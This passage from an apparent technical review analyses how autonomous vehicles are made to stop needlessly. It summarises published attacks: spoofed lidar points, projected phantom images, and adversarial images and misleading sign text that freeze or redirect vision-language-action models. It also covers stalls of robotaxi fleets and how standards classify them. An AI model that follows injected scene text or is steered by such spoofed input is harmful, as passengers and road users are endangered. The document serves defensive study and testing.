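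Cao and colleagues did not attack a moving car. They acknowledge that hitting a moving car's lidar accurately enough would be difficult, and that only road tests could show whether it is feasible.

### Images that driver-assistance systems took for real

Cameras have a similar weakness. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested two driver-assistance systems, Tesla's in the Model X and the Mobileye 630, both of which leave a human driver in charge. When the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards it at 18 mph, the car treated the image as a person and braked to 14 mph. The Mobileye system gave false notifications in response to a projected road sign.

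In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into a video advertisement for half a second. The Tesla recognised the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. At 18 mph a car travels only about 4 m before such a sign disappears, so a tester who checks only what is visible after the car stops would find no sign. The sensor log therefore has to cover the moments before braking began.

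In this test, the television playing the advertisement stood in the middle of the road, so the car may have stopped for the television itself. A run with the unaltered advertisement would have checked this, but the short published account doesn't mention one. The researchers' explanation is still likely because the car recognised the stop sign, and the projected pedestrian test put no such object in the car's path.

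A stop sign isn't an obstacle, so correcting the object list alone would not have removed this stop. The tester would have to correct the list of signs too.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, and neither could have measured depth in a flat image. Nassi and colleagues conclude that the car resolved the disagreement between its sensors by treating the phantom as real. This is the same preference for caution that planners show, but it acts one stage before planning.

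### What changed with newer sensors

The lidar result is now out of date. Researchers from UC Irvine and Keio University later tested nine lidar models, old and new. In Newswise's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology Vulnerable to Road Object Spoofing and Vanishing Attacks*, team member Sato explains that creating a false object of a chosen shape works only on first-generation models. Newer ones vary the timing of their laser pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which makes it much harder for an outside signal to pass as a reflection. Pulse signatures reduced false points but did not eliminate them. The team also found a way to make newer lidars miss real objects, but that is mainly a collision risk.

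*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a more recent study, also describes these features as an effective defence. Its attack uses false points to corrupt a car's estimate of its own position, and may work less well on lidars with these features. Position errors matter for diagnosis because they shift every object relative to the map. A box that perception has located correctly relative to the car can then appear to be in the lane. A tester who corrects the object list should therefore also correct the car's position.

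Cao and colleagues' 75% figure comes from testing a method against one version of Apollo, so it is weak evidence about a fleet with newer sensors. An assessor needs to know which lidar a vehicle carries before applying the figure to it.

### Phantoms in fuzzing tests

Phantom obstacles also occur without an attacker. Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 simulated rounds of Apollo 7.0 among ordinary cars, pedestrians and a few animals, with no interference with the sensors. In one case, Apollo braked for a nonexistent obstacle directly in front of it. They had the true positions from the simulator, so they could trace the stop to perception.

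We can't estimate how often this happens from one case in 1,200 rounds. Each round lasted five seconds, and the researchers continued only selected ones for up to 45 seconds to see what the car would do. Their search also favoured scenes that activated new parts of the neural networks or contained objects Apollo had missed, and neither goal leads specifically to phantoms. The count is slightly uncertain too, since they report 11 rounds with bad outcomes but describe 13 outcomes (eight collisions, four wrong destinations and one needless stop).

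False detections seem to have been more common than false stops, judging by the precision figures. With camera and lidar combined, average precision was below 50% in 15 of 300 rounds. The scenes contained only one to three real objects, so a single phantom could halve the score. Most phantoms probably did not affect the planner because they were brief or outside the car's path.

*FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) inserted false lidar points into a simulated city drive using Autoware.Universe, a newer version of Autoware than the one PlanFuzz examined. The car's response depended on where the points were. Points about 30 m ahead and outside the lane caused no unsafe change in its behaviour. Points at the same distance but in the middle of the car's path made Autoware perceive an obstacle and plan to slow down. Points close to the car and across its path made it stop, and it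 could find no way round.

The comparison suggests that the planner responded sensibly to a false object, since it slowed for something distant and stopped for something nearby. But this was a first demonstration of the tool, and Roberts and colleagues give no statistics. The comparison also doesn't settle whether Autoware still keeps too large a margin from roadside objects, because the older fault needed objects on both sides of the lane.

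### Stops caused through prediction

Prediction can turn a small perception error into a large one. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed objects near a parked car. The objects disturbed the lidar-based detection of the car, and the prediction software then expected it to move.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parked car's estimated position drifts 0.3 m towards the lane in half a second. The software calculates a speed of 0.6 m/s. If it projects that movement five seconds ahead, it predicts that the car will be 3 m further over, in the middle of the lane. Braking would be a reasonable response by a planner that received this forecast, although the 0.3 m error alone might not have mattered.

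This case matches the third row of the diagnostic table. Substituting true positions removes the stop because the parked car no longer seems to drift. Substituting true forecasts also removes it because they show the car staying parked. A tester who stopped after correcting the positions would blame perception and might never investigate why the prediction software relied on such a short, jerky movement.

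Lou and colleagues reported a collision rate of up to 63% on a public driving dataset and demonstrated the attack on a test car. That rate doesn't measure needless stops, so it's unclear how often the attack would only delay a car. Their attack is closer than a laser attack to the kind Wan and colleagues assume, because its objects send no false signals. But those objects have to be placed where they mislead the detector, whereas the boxes and bicycles in the PlanFuzz tests caused stops even when the planner had their exact positions.

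The planner can misjudge what other road users intend even when the prediction software is right. Apollo's planner has rules that make the car stop for a pedestrian walking away from the road, or wait behind a parked vehicle as if it were in a queue. A perfect forecast would not change either result, so the replays would correctly identify both as planner faults.

### Models that turn images and text into actions

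Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, so they may have no object list or forecast for a tester to correct.

*FreezeVLA* (2025) describes images altered to make vision-language-action models stop acting and ignore further instructions. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models and four robotics benchmarks, and a single image often worked with many different instructions. These results concern robots that handle objects, and the attacker changed the image the model received, which is different from leaving a box beside a road. They are evidence that a model can learn to produce inaction as a valid output, but there is no evidence yet that ordinary street objects would trigger it.

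The attack in *CHAI* (2025) is closer to real road conditions because it puts misleading written commands on signs in the scene. It was tested on drones, a driving model and a small robotic vehicle. The driving tests looked at whether the model obeyed a false command, such as one to turn, and did not measure how often a car would freeze. Neither study shows that a sign or an image can stall a commercial robotaxi.

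A tester can still separate causes in these models by editing the scene. If a car stops near a sign, the tester can change the words while keeping the sign's size, colour and position the same. If the car no longer stops, the model was responding to the text. If it still stops, the tester can remove the sign, then the objects around it one by one. This method takes more runs than replacing an object list, and it shows what the car reacted to but not where in the network the error arose. It would also suit mixed designs like Waymo's, in which a vision-language model can influence the route.

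### Whether a planner that brakes for a phantom is at fault

Stopping for a phantom obstacle is arguably not a planner fault. The planner has to act on the objects it receives, and one that ignored a convincing phantom vehicle 5 m ahead would also drive into real ones. Planning invariants support this view, because an object in the lane breaks their conditions, so the stop doesn't violate them. If the stop disappears when the tester supplies true object positions, the developer should fix perception.

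A planner can also be held responsible for how it handles doubtful information. Besides an object's position, it may know how long the object has existed, how confident the detector is and whether a second sensor agrees. If it has this information and still brakes as hard for a faint object seen by one sensor as for a solid one seen by three, it has made a poor decision. Nassi and colleagues showed that such evidence can exist even in a single camera image. Their software checked an object's light, context, surface and depth, and reached a true-positive rate of 0.994 with no false positives.

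The second answer is convincing only if the perception system tells the planner how uncertain it is that an object is real. If it passes on only a list of objects, the planner isn't at fault for treating them all as real, and the fault lies in the developer's choice to leave out the uncertainty.

To tell a planner fault from a perception error, a tester can put a real object where the phantom was and run the scene again. If braking would be right for the real object, the planner's first reaction to the phantom was right too. The tester then watches what the car does after it stops. A driver who finds a stationary obstacle a few metres ahead will look for a way round or back up, while Apollo 3.0 stays put because the obstacle is closer than 15 m. The sudden stop in Cao and colleagues' first recording is therefore a perception error, but never looking for a way past a nearby obstacle is a planner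 fault, which a real obstacle would also reveal.

The distinction matters less to a regulator who assesses the whole vehicle, because a stop for nothing is unjustified and holds up the people behind the car just as much whichever module was responsible.

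## What blocked and stalled robotaxis show

Outsiders can't read the code that commercial robotaxis run, so they have to judge the cars largely by how they behave on the street. People have blocked robotaxis on purpose, and robotaxis have also stalled when nobody was trying to stop them.

These incidents can be sorted by whether someone caused the stop and whether a human driver would have been stuck too. In a deliberate obstruction, someone physically blocks the car in a way that would also stop a human driver. If someone holds the car in place with something a human driver would get past, they have exploited a planning rule. Semantic denial of service belongs in this second group. An unprovoked stall has no attacker.

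| Incident | Type | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car halts near cones, 2021 | Unprovoked stall | No official cause for the stop |
| Protesters put cones on driverless cars, San Francisco, 2023 | Deliberate obstruction | Opposition to robotaxi expansion |
| Crowd climbs on Waymo cars, San Francisco, September 2025 | Deliberate obstruction | People on and around the cars |
| Power cut, San Francisco, December 2025 | Unprovoked stall | Backlog of requests to remote staff |
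| Attacker keeps a Waymo car from leaving, January 2026 | Exploited rule | A person was too close for the car to drive off |
| Apollo Go cars stop across Wuhan, March 2026 | Unprovoked stall | "System failure" |
| Waymo cars stall after fireworks, San Francisco, July 2026 | Unprovoked stall | Heavy traffic, road closures and empty batteries |
| Man stops Waymo cars with his own car and cones, Denver, autumn 2026 | Deliberate obstruction, possibly also an exploited rule | Motive unknown |

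### People who block cars on purpose

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a group campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and its competitor Cruise in San Francisco, posted a video of its members disabling driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). An organiser told local broadcaster KQED that the group didn't really need cones to show how vulnerable the cars were. Dozens of the cars had once clogged a residential cul-de-sac on their own. Both companies replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers, which may be true but doesn't address the stops.

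The protests are weak evidence of a planner fault. A car with a loose object on its hood should stay where it is. A human driver would also stop, then get out and remove the cone, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do that. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) describes a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District where men climbed onto a Waymo car, and at one point three of the cars had stalled. This is also weak evidence of a fault, because no driving software should pull away with a person on the roof.

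The Denver case is harder to classify. Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a man pulls his car in front of the robotaxis, sets out cones to trap them and throws eggs at them. He did this seven times in October. On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police believe he is behind at least 30 eggings since September.

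Both articles draw on the *Denver Post* but report the cost differently. Tangermann puts the total at roughly $2,000, while Stumpf writes that Waymo paid up to $2,000 to clean the cars and also had to take them out of service. If $2,000 covers only the seven incidents in October, each cost less than $300 on average, not counting lost fares.

A spokesman for the district attorney told the *Denver Post* that prosecutors didn't believe a crime had been committed, because there was no damage. He told *Denverite*, a local news site, that his office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Waymo disputes that there was no damage. The prosecutors' argument is about the eggs, so it doesn't settle whether blocking the cars could be an offence by itself.

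The Corolla is a real obstruction that would have stopped a human driver too, but the cones may not be. Tangermann writes that the cars treat cones as no-go zones, but later in the same article he says the cones obstruct the cameras. Neither explanation comes from Waymo. If the cars would stay stopped among a few cones after the Corolla left, even with room to drive around them, then the man was also exploiting a planning rule. A tester could check this by replaying one of the recordings with the Corolla removed.

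Wan and colleagues suggested that a rival company might carry out such attacks. The Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, and Lyft's ride-hailing service competes with Waymo, so Tangermann speculates that the man resents driverless taxis. Police have not identified him, and nobody has confirmed a motive.

### Whether people exploit cars that always yield

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to argue that cautious cars encourage this sort of behaviour. Pedestrians now hesitate to step in front of a car partly because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. If they know a driverless car will always yield, they can cross whenever they like. Millard-Ball expected this to make city neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but also to slow driverless cars enough to put off buyers and passengers.

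The core of the argument fits in one line. A pedestrian steps out if

*b* > *p* × *L*,

where *b* is the benefit of not waiting, *p* is the chance that the car fails to stop and *L* is the harm if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing now is worth $0.20 to the pedestrian and being hit would cost them $1 million. If one driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, the expected harm is $10 and the pedestrian waits. If the chance falls to one in 100 million, the expected harm is one cent and the pedestrian crosses.

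Someone who wants to stop the car also has to consider the law. Their condition is

*b* > *p* × *L* + *q* × *F*,

where *q* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty. Robotaxis carry many cameras, so *q* ought to be high. In Denver the police have photographs, video and the car's registration, and still have no name. As long as prosecutors see no crime, *F* is close to zero as well.

In the clearest case of someone exploiting a car's caution, a man attacked a Waymo car with passengers inside in January 2026, and the car did not drive off while he stood close to it. According to Wilkins, calls to the police and to Waymo's customer service did little to help during the attack. The car left only when a crowd cheering the man on distracted him and he moved far enough away. A human driver would probably have edged or reversed away much sooner. One passenger, a tech worker named Fulop,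 said he would avoid the cars at night until Waymo changed its policy on pedestrians.

People have also blocked the cars' sensors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 853* records a night ride in San Francisco when someone blocked a Waymo's sensors and the two passengers felt trapped. Waymo's support staff reportedly advised them to stay in the car.

People have harassed self-driving cars even when a human was at the wheel. Stern's *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* describes a driver who tailgated a Waymo vehicle in Arizona in March 2018 and tried to force it off the road while a Waymo employee was driving. The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021) reported that several people egged the company's vans in 2020, and that one of them followed the vans all day to hit more of them. The Denver eggings look similar.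 Dislike of the company or the technology explains such attacks at least as well as the knowledge that the cars will yield.

Millard-Ball predicted that ordinary pedestrians would step out in front of self-driving cars to save a few seconds, and none of these incidents tests that. The news covers protests and assaults, but not a pedestrian who makes a robotaxi brake by stepping out in front of it. A fair test would be to film the same crossing for several days and compare how often people step out in front of robotaxis and in front of ordinary cars. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, so any such behaviour hasn't made the service unworkable, but it may have made the rides slower.

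### Cars that stalled without an attacker

Wan and colleagues discuss a 2021 video in which traffic cones held up a Waymo car and advice from remote staff made the problem worse. This is the incident closest to the laboratory faults. Nobody had arranged the cones to trap the car, so a harmless scene caused the long halt by chance.

The incident still does not perfectly match Wan and colleagues' car-park test. The box and the bin in that test had no meaning for traffic, whereas cones usually mark something drivers should avoid, so some hesitation near them is reasonable even when the lane is open. The incident is also more than five years old, and Waymo has changed its software a great deal since.

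The largest stall of 2026 happened on 31 March, when cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., and nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). China then stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

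When a hundred robotaxis stop on the same evening, a shared cause such as a failed network or central service is much more likely than the seven faults that PlanFuzz found in Apollo, although Baidu develops both the robotaxis and Apollo. The objects beside the road that trigger those faults would stop cars one at a time, as each car reached them.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in the gridlock after a fireworks display. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them. KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (ALT 98.7 FM, 2026) blamed the congestion on the number of travellers and unplanned road closures, and added that Waymo was looking for ways to cope better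 with major disruptions.

The cars that crews towed stopped because their batteries were empty, not because they planned too cautiously, and many human drivers were stuck in the same traffic. If there was a fault, it was sending cars into the crowd without enough charge to get out. Empty batteries may not explain all the other stopped cars.

The only public record of a smaller stall is often a video. In one from May 2026, a woman sat behind two stationary Waymo cars through ten green lights and then called 911. She was there for about 50 minutes, according to Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'*. A video like this is good evidence that the cars didn't move, but not of whether the cause was a planner fault, a broken sensor or a lost connection.

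### The San Francisco power cut

The best-documented stall began on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go and waits at the junction for the reply.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that some traffic signals were out from noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them at first. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions with dark signals and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

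That day, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Between noon and 11 p.m., they made 1,593 stops there that met the Commission's definition of a "stoppage event", a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly reported more than 1,500 stalled cars.

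After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, just over 60 in total, and Waymo notes that some of these were parked out of the way of traffic.

The definition works like the immobility timers that testers use in simulators, and it has the same weakness. The total would not include a stop of a minute and a half. Waymo points out that it does include cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed the help it received. The objection is fair, but it also means the total can't be used to confirm or rule out planner faults.

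Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for the evening as a whole, but the backlog could only form because the software made cars wait for confirmation at junctions that most human drivers would have crossed in turn.

Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced this rule's confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting them to its current scale. Waymo thus confirmed, for one rule in a deployed fleet, the conservatism that Wan and colleagues could only infer.

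Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule's wait for confirmation caused long stops at only a minority of them.

### How remote assistance becomes a bottleneck

A car's request for help causes little delay when someone is free to answer it. Delays grow when many cars send requests at once, because they all depend on the same staff.

In an example with invented numbers, 600 cars are driving in an area without power, and each moving car reaches a dark junction every four minutes. Ten remote staff each deal with one request a minute. At first the cars send a request at 4% of the junctions they reach:

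600 / 4 × 0.04 = 6 requests a minute

The staff can keep up, and a car waits about a minute. Then the traffic gets heavier, the junctions become harder to interpret and the share rises to 8%. That makes 12 requests a minute, two more than the staff can answer, so the number of stationary cars grows by about two a minute. The growth slows over the next hour or two, because a car that is waiting doesn't reach any more junctions. It ends when the cars that are still moving send exactly ten requests a minute. If *N* cars are stationary, that happens when

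(600 − *N*) / 4 × 0.08 = 10, which means *N* = 100.

The staff release ten cars a minute, so each of the 100 stands still for ten minutes on average.

| Share of junctions at which a car sends a request | Stationary cars | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | 1 minute |
| 8% | 100 | 10 minutes |
| 12% | 267 | 27 minutes |

Doubling the share makes the wait ten times as long. This could explain why the same cautious rule was harmless in San Francisco for five hours and then caused gridlock within an hour.

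Real queues can be worse than the example, which treats every car as independent. Smith, a law scholar who works on automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If three cars stand in a line, advice to the last one is useless until the first has moved. Smith has also seen companies manage requests for help badly, and warns that a poor system for sorting them can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

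Before Waymo published its account, Smith also considered whether the power cut had disrupted wireless communication or the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the backlog explanation but doesn't cover how well the company sorted the requests. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since set up a form of triage.

At a city hearing in March 2026, a San Francisco supervisor objected that some of the remote staff work in the Philippines. Distance probably mattered very little, because Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, a difference of a tenth of a second when waits last several minutes. What staff are allowed to do may matter more. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reported in February 2026 that only the Event Response Team, which is based in the US, can move a stopped car. Cars that need more than advice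 therefore depend on a smaller group.

During the power cut, city staff called the telephone line for police and firefighters 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out" to remote staff, a product manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In the example, bringing the share back down from 8% to 4% would clear the queue without new staff. But such alerts help only with causes the company has recognised, so they would not have helped cars that stopped for some other reason on the same evening.

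An attacker would find it hard to create a backlog like this by stopping cars one by one. With a share of 4%, the staff in the example could handle four more requests a minute, or 240 an hour. The man in Denver caused about 30 incidents in roughly three months. Exploiting a planner fault could be more efficient, because the whole fleet runs the same software and a scene that stops one car may stop the next. Even then, it would affect only the cars on that street, and an operator that noticed the pattern could reroute the others.

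### Gaps in the public record

No incident described here clearly matches the roadside-object attacks that Wan and colleagues studied. The 2021 cone incident comes closest, but nobody put the cones there to stop the car. The Denver incident involved an attacker, but he used a real obstruction.

This absence is weak evidence that deployed fleets are free of such faults. If a car stopped for two boxes beside the lane and a remote worker got it moving again three minutes later, passers-by would have seen only a slow taxi. The stop might appear in the operator's records, but those are rarely public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the Commission its figures for the power cut. Waymo released them three weeks later but maintains that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential. According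 to SFCTA, its representatives also declined at the March hearing to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.

Smith wants operators to explain after each incident what happened and why, and to say what they don't yet know. To identify planner faults, a regulator would need more than the number of stops. It would need records of the objects the car had detected when it stopped, the request it sent, the advice it received, and whether it moved off before anything in the scene had changed. If a car moves off after receiving advice while every object stays where it was, the objects probably weren't blocking it. Such stops are worth replaying with corrected inputs, and an operator could find them in its logs automatically.

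## Deciding whether a forced stop is a safety or an availability failure

After a tester confirms an unjustified stop and traces its cause, someone has to decide how serious it is. That decision affects how soon the developer fixes the fault and whether a regulator can restrict the fleet. Engineers use "availability" for whether a service works when people need it, and "safety" for whether it could injure someone. A forced stop harms availability, but people disagree about whether it is also a safety failure.

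### Three positions

Wan and colleagues define the harm as lost service. By their count, eight of the nine faults can keep the car from its destination, and only one is purely an emergency stop. A stationary car can't run anyone over, and drivers behind it have a duty to keep their distance, which also supports treating these stops as availability failures. If developers treat every needless stop as a safety defect, they may make the planner less cautious to reduce the number of stops, and the car may then hit someone.

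*SafePlanner* takes the opposite view and counts immobility as a hazard alongside collisions, arguing that a planner that stops indefinitely threatens safety as well as usability. Despite their definition, Wan and colleagues also recognise that hard braking on an exit ramp could hurt people and that a stopped car can force other drivers into the oncoming lane, as a Waymo car did in 2021 when it halted near traffic cones. On this view, a forced stop can be a safety failure even when the stopped car is safe, because it endangers the people around it.

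The third position is that a forced stop can be either kind of failure, depending on where and how the car stops. This fits the evidence best, but it takes more work because the assessor needs to know the speed, braking and location of each stop. The assessor also can't give a planner fault a single grade without first deciding which of its possible stops to consider.

### The gap a following driver needs

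Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, when its planner wrongly rejects the lane and brakes to a halt. The driver behind is going at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so that distance cancels out. The gap has to cover only what the second car travels before its driver brakes:

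*v* × *t* = 27.8 × 1.5 = 41.7 m

A driver who keeps the commonly advised two seconds behind has 55.6 m and stops in time, but a driver one second behind has only 27.8 m and hits the car ahead. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the speed difference at impact is 8 × 1.5 = 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

Even two seconds may be too little if the robotaxi has better brakes or tyres. If it brakes at *a*₁ = 8 m/s² and the car behind manages only *a*₂ = 6 m/s², the gap has to be

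*v* × *t* + (*v*²/2) × (1/*a*₂ − 1/*a*₁) = 41.7 + 16.1 ≈ 58 m.

Now suppose the same planner makes the same mistake on an empty residential street. The car is doing 30 km/h and slows at 1.5 m/s², so it takes almost six seconds to stop. If there were a car behind it, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s² would need a gap of only about 2.3 m to avoid a collision. The planner outputs "stop" in both cases, but only the stop at 100 km/h is likely to injure anyone.

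Where a car stops matters separately from how abruptly it brakes. On a fast road, even a car that brakes gently is dangerous, because it is an obstacle once it has stopped. A driver who comes round a bend at 100 km/h, with the same reaction time and brakes, needs about 106 m to stop.

### How the standards divide the problem

International standards for road vehicles cover parts of this problem. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, including software that behaves in a way its designers did not intend. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise when the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

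By this division, the coding mistake in Apollo's view calculation belongs under ISO 26262, and the other eight faults that PlanFuzz found belong under ISO 21448 because they come from overcautious design. *SafePlanner* uses similar language, describing what it looks for as "functional insufficiencies" in the planner.

Both standards concern physical harm to people. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. A hard stop on a motorway could kill someone, and a driver one second behind can do little to avoid a collision. A gentle stop on an empty street injures nobody, so it creates no safety requirement under this method, even if the car stays there all day.

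The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 can account for that lost day because it rates the impact of an attack separately for safety, finance, operation and privacy, on a scale from negligible to severe. The ratings below are illustrative and cover two stops that the same fault might cause.

| Impact | Hard stop on a motorway that causes a crash | Gentle, permanent stop on an empty street |
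|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | Negligible |
| Financial | Major | Moderate |
| Operational | Severe | Severe |
| Privacy | Negligible | Negligible |

Under this standard, a stop can be both a safety and an availability failure, because each scale measures a different loss and one event can score on several. The motorway crash injures people, damages cars and ends the trip, and a high score for injury doesn't reduce the score for the lost trip.

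Whether ISO/SAE 21434 applies is less clear, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers a stop caused by two boxes that a shopkeeper left beside the lane, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. If an attacker left the same boxes there, the safety team could treat the stop as a security problem while the security team treats it as a planning error, and neither may fix it.

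The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for commercial service, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a way to close this gap. They require each company to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe. It must address functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department acknowledges that no single standard covers automated driving, and it leaves companies to explain which ones they used. An assessor can check whether any part of the safety case covers stops caused by harmless objects. If none does, the company has missed the problem, whichever standard it falls under.

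### Crashes after needless braking

Of the self-driving car crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, 58% were rear-end collisions, according to a journal article cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. The figure is weak evidence about needless stops because it doesn't show how many of the cars had a good reason to brake. It also may not apply to all roads, since the article's title refers to crashes at intersections, where rear-end collisions are common anyway.

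Investigations by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, give more direct evidence.

| Vehicles | Reported harm | Status of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | Several rear-end collisions | Closed in August 2024 after a software recall |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | No collisions identified | Closed on 29 June 2026 without action by Tesla |
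| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | 31 complaints alleging a crash, 50 alleging an injury | Moved to engineering analysis, a more detailed stage |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | 3 crashes and 8 injuries in consumer complaints | Moved to engineering analysis |

The Cruise case is the only one in the table that involves driverless cars. According to the Assembly's paper, NHTSA acted on complaints of inappropriate hard braking, and the recall fixed the software's miscalculations. The case supports the view that needless braking can be a safety defect in a robotaxi, although the paper doesn't say what the cars braked for.

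By contrast, NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation, described in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The investigation covered 695,000 cars, and owners of about 25,900 had reported problems to NHTSA or Tesla. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead.

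The size of the slowdown helps explain why there were no crashes. If a car loses 20 mph in one second and then holds its speed, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of about 16 m, compared with 42 m in the example of a full stop from 100 km/h. Tesla drivers could also override the braking by pressing the accelerator, and they typically did. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to do this, so the Tesla result is weak evidence that a driverless car can brake to a complete halt safely.

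The two Honda investigations concern automatic emergency braking, which the Tesla investigation excluded. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about the CR-V and Accord, about 2% of which alleged a crash. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes rapid deceleration that increases the risk of a collision and estimates that 295,125 cars could be affected. These figures come from the documents that opened the engineering analyses, so they are allegations and do not establish what caused each crash.

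None of these cases involved someone arranging objects to make a car brake, and Wan and colleagues' exit-ramp collision happened only in simulation. The evidence shows that needless braking can cause crashes, and that the risk depends on how hard the car brakes and whether it stops completely. We can't tell from this evidence how often a semantic denial of service would injure anyone.

### Delays to fire crews and police

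A stopped car can also put people at risk without a collision. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked state regulators to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially citywide. Its letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, describes 911 calls about driverless cars that obstructed traffic for a few minutes to hours. The reported incidents were concentrated downtown, at junctions, and on streets with bus or cycle routes.

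The authority thought the 911 calls captured only a fraction of the stops. Most reported stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911 about a stationary car. Underreporting also skews the reported locations, since people are more likely to notice a stopped car on a busy street.

In August 2023, according to the Assembly's paper, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the state's motor vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, but it instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. During the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, dispatchers had to call Waymo repeatedly to get cars moved.

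These accounts are good evidence that stopped cars obstructed crews and took up dispatchers' time. The Assembly's paper doesn't record how long any crew was delayed or whether anyone suffered as a result, so the size of the harm is uncertain. But the accounts weaken the argument that a stop is harmless if the car hits nobody, because a car that stops gently outside a fire station can do more harm than one that brakes hard on an empty road.

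### What California requires

In 2024, California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put the law into effect through revised regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, which it summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

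Since 1 July 2026, a company that runs driverless cars has had to:

- answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, through a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice link in the car
- have remote staff who can immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- tell its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency geofencing message, which marks that area as closed.

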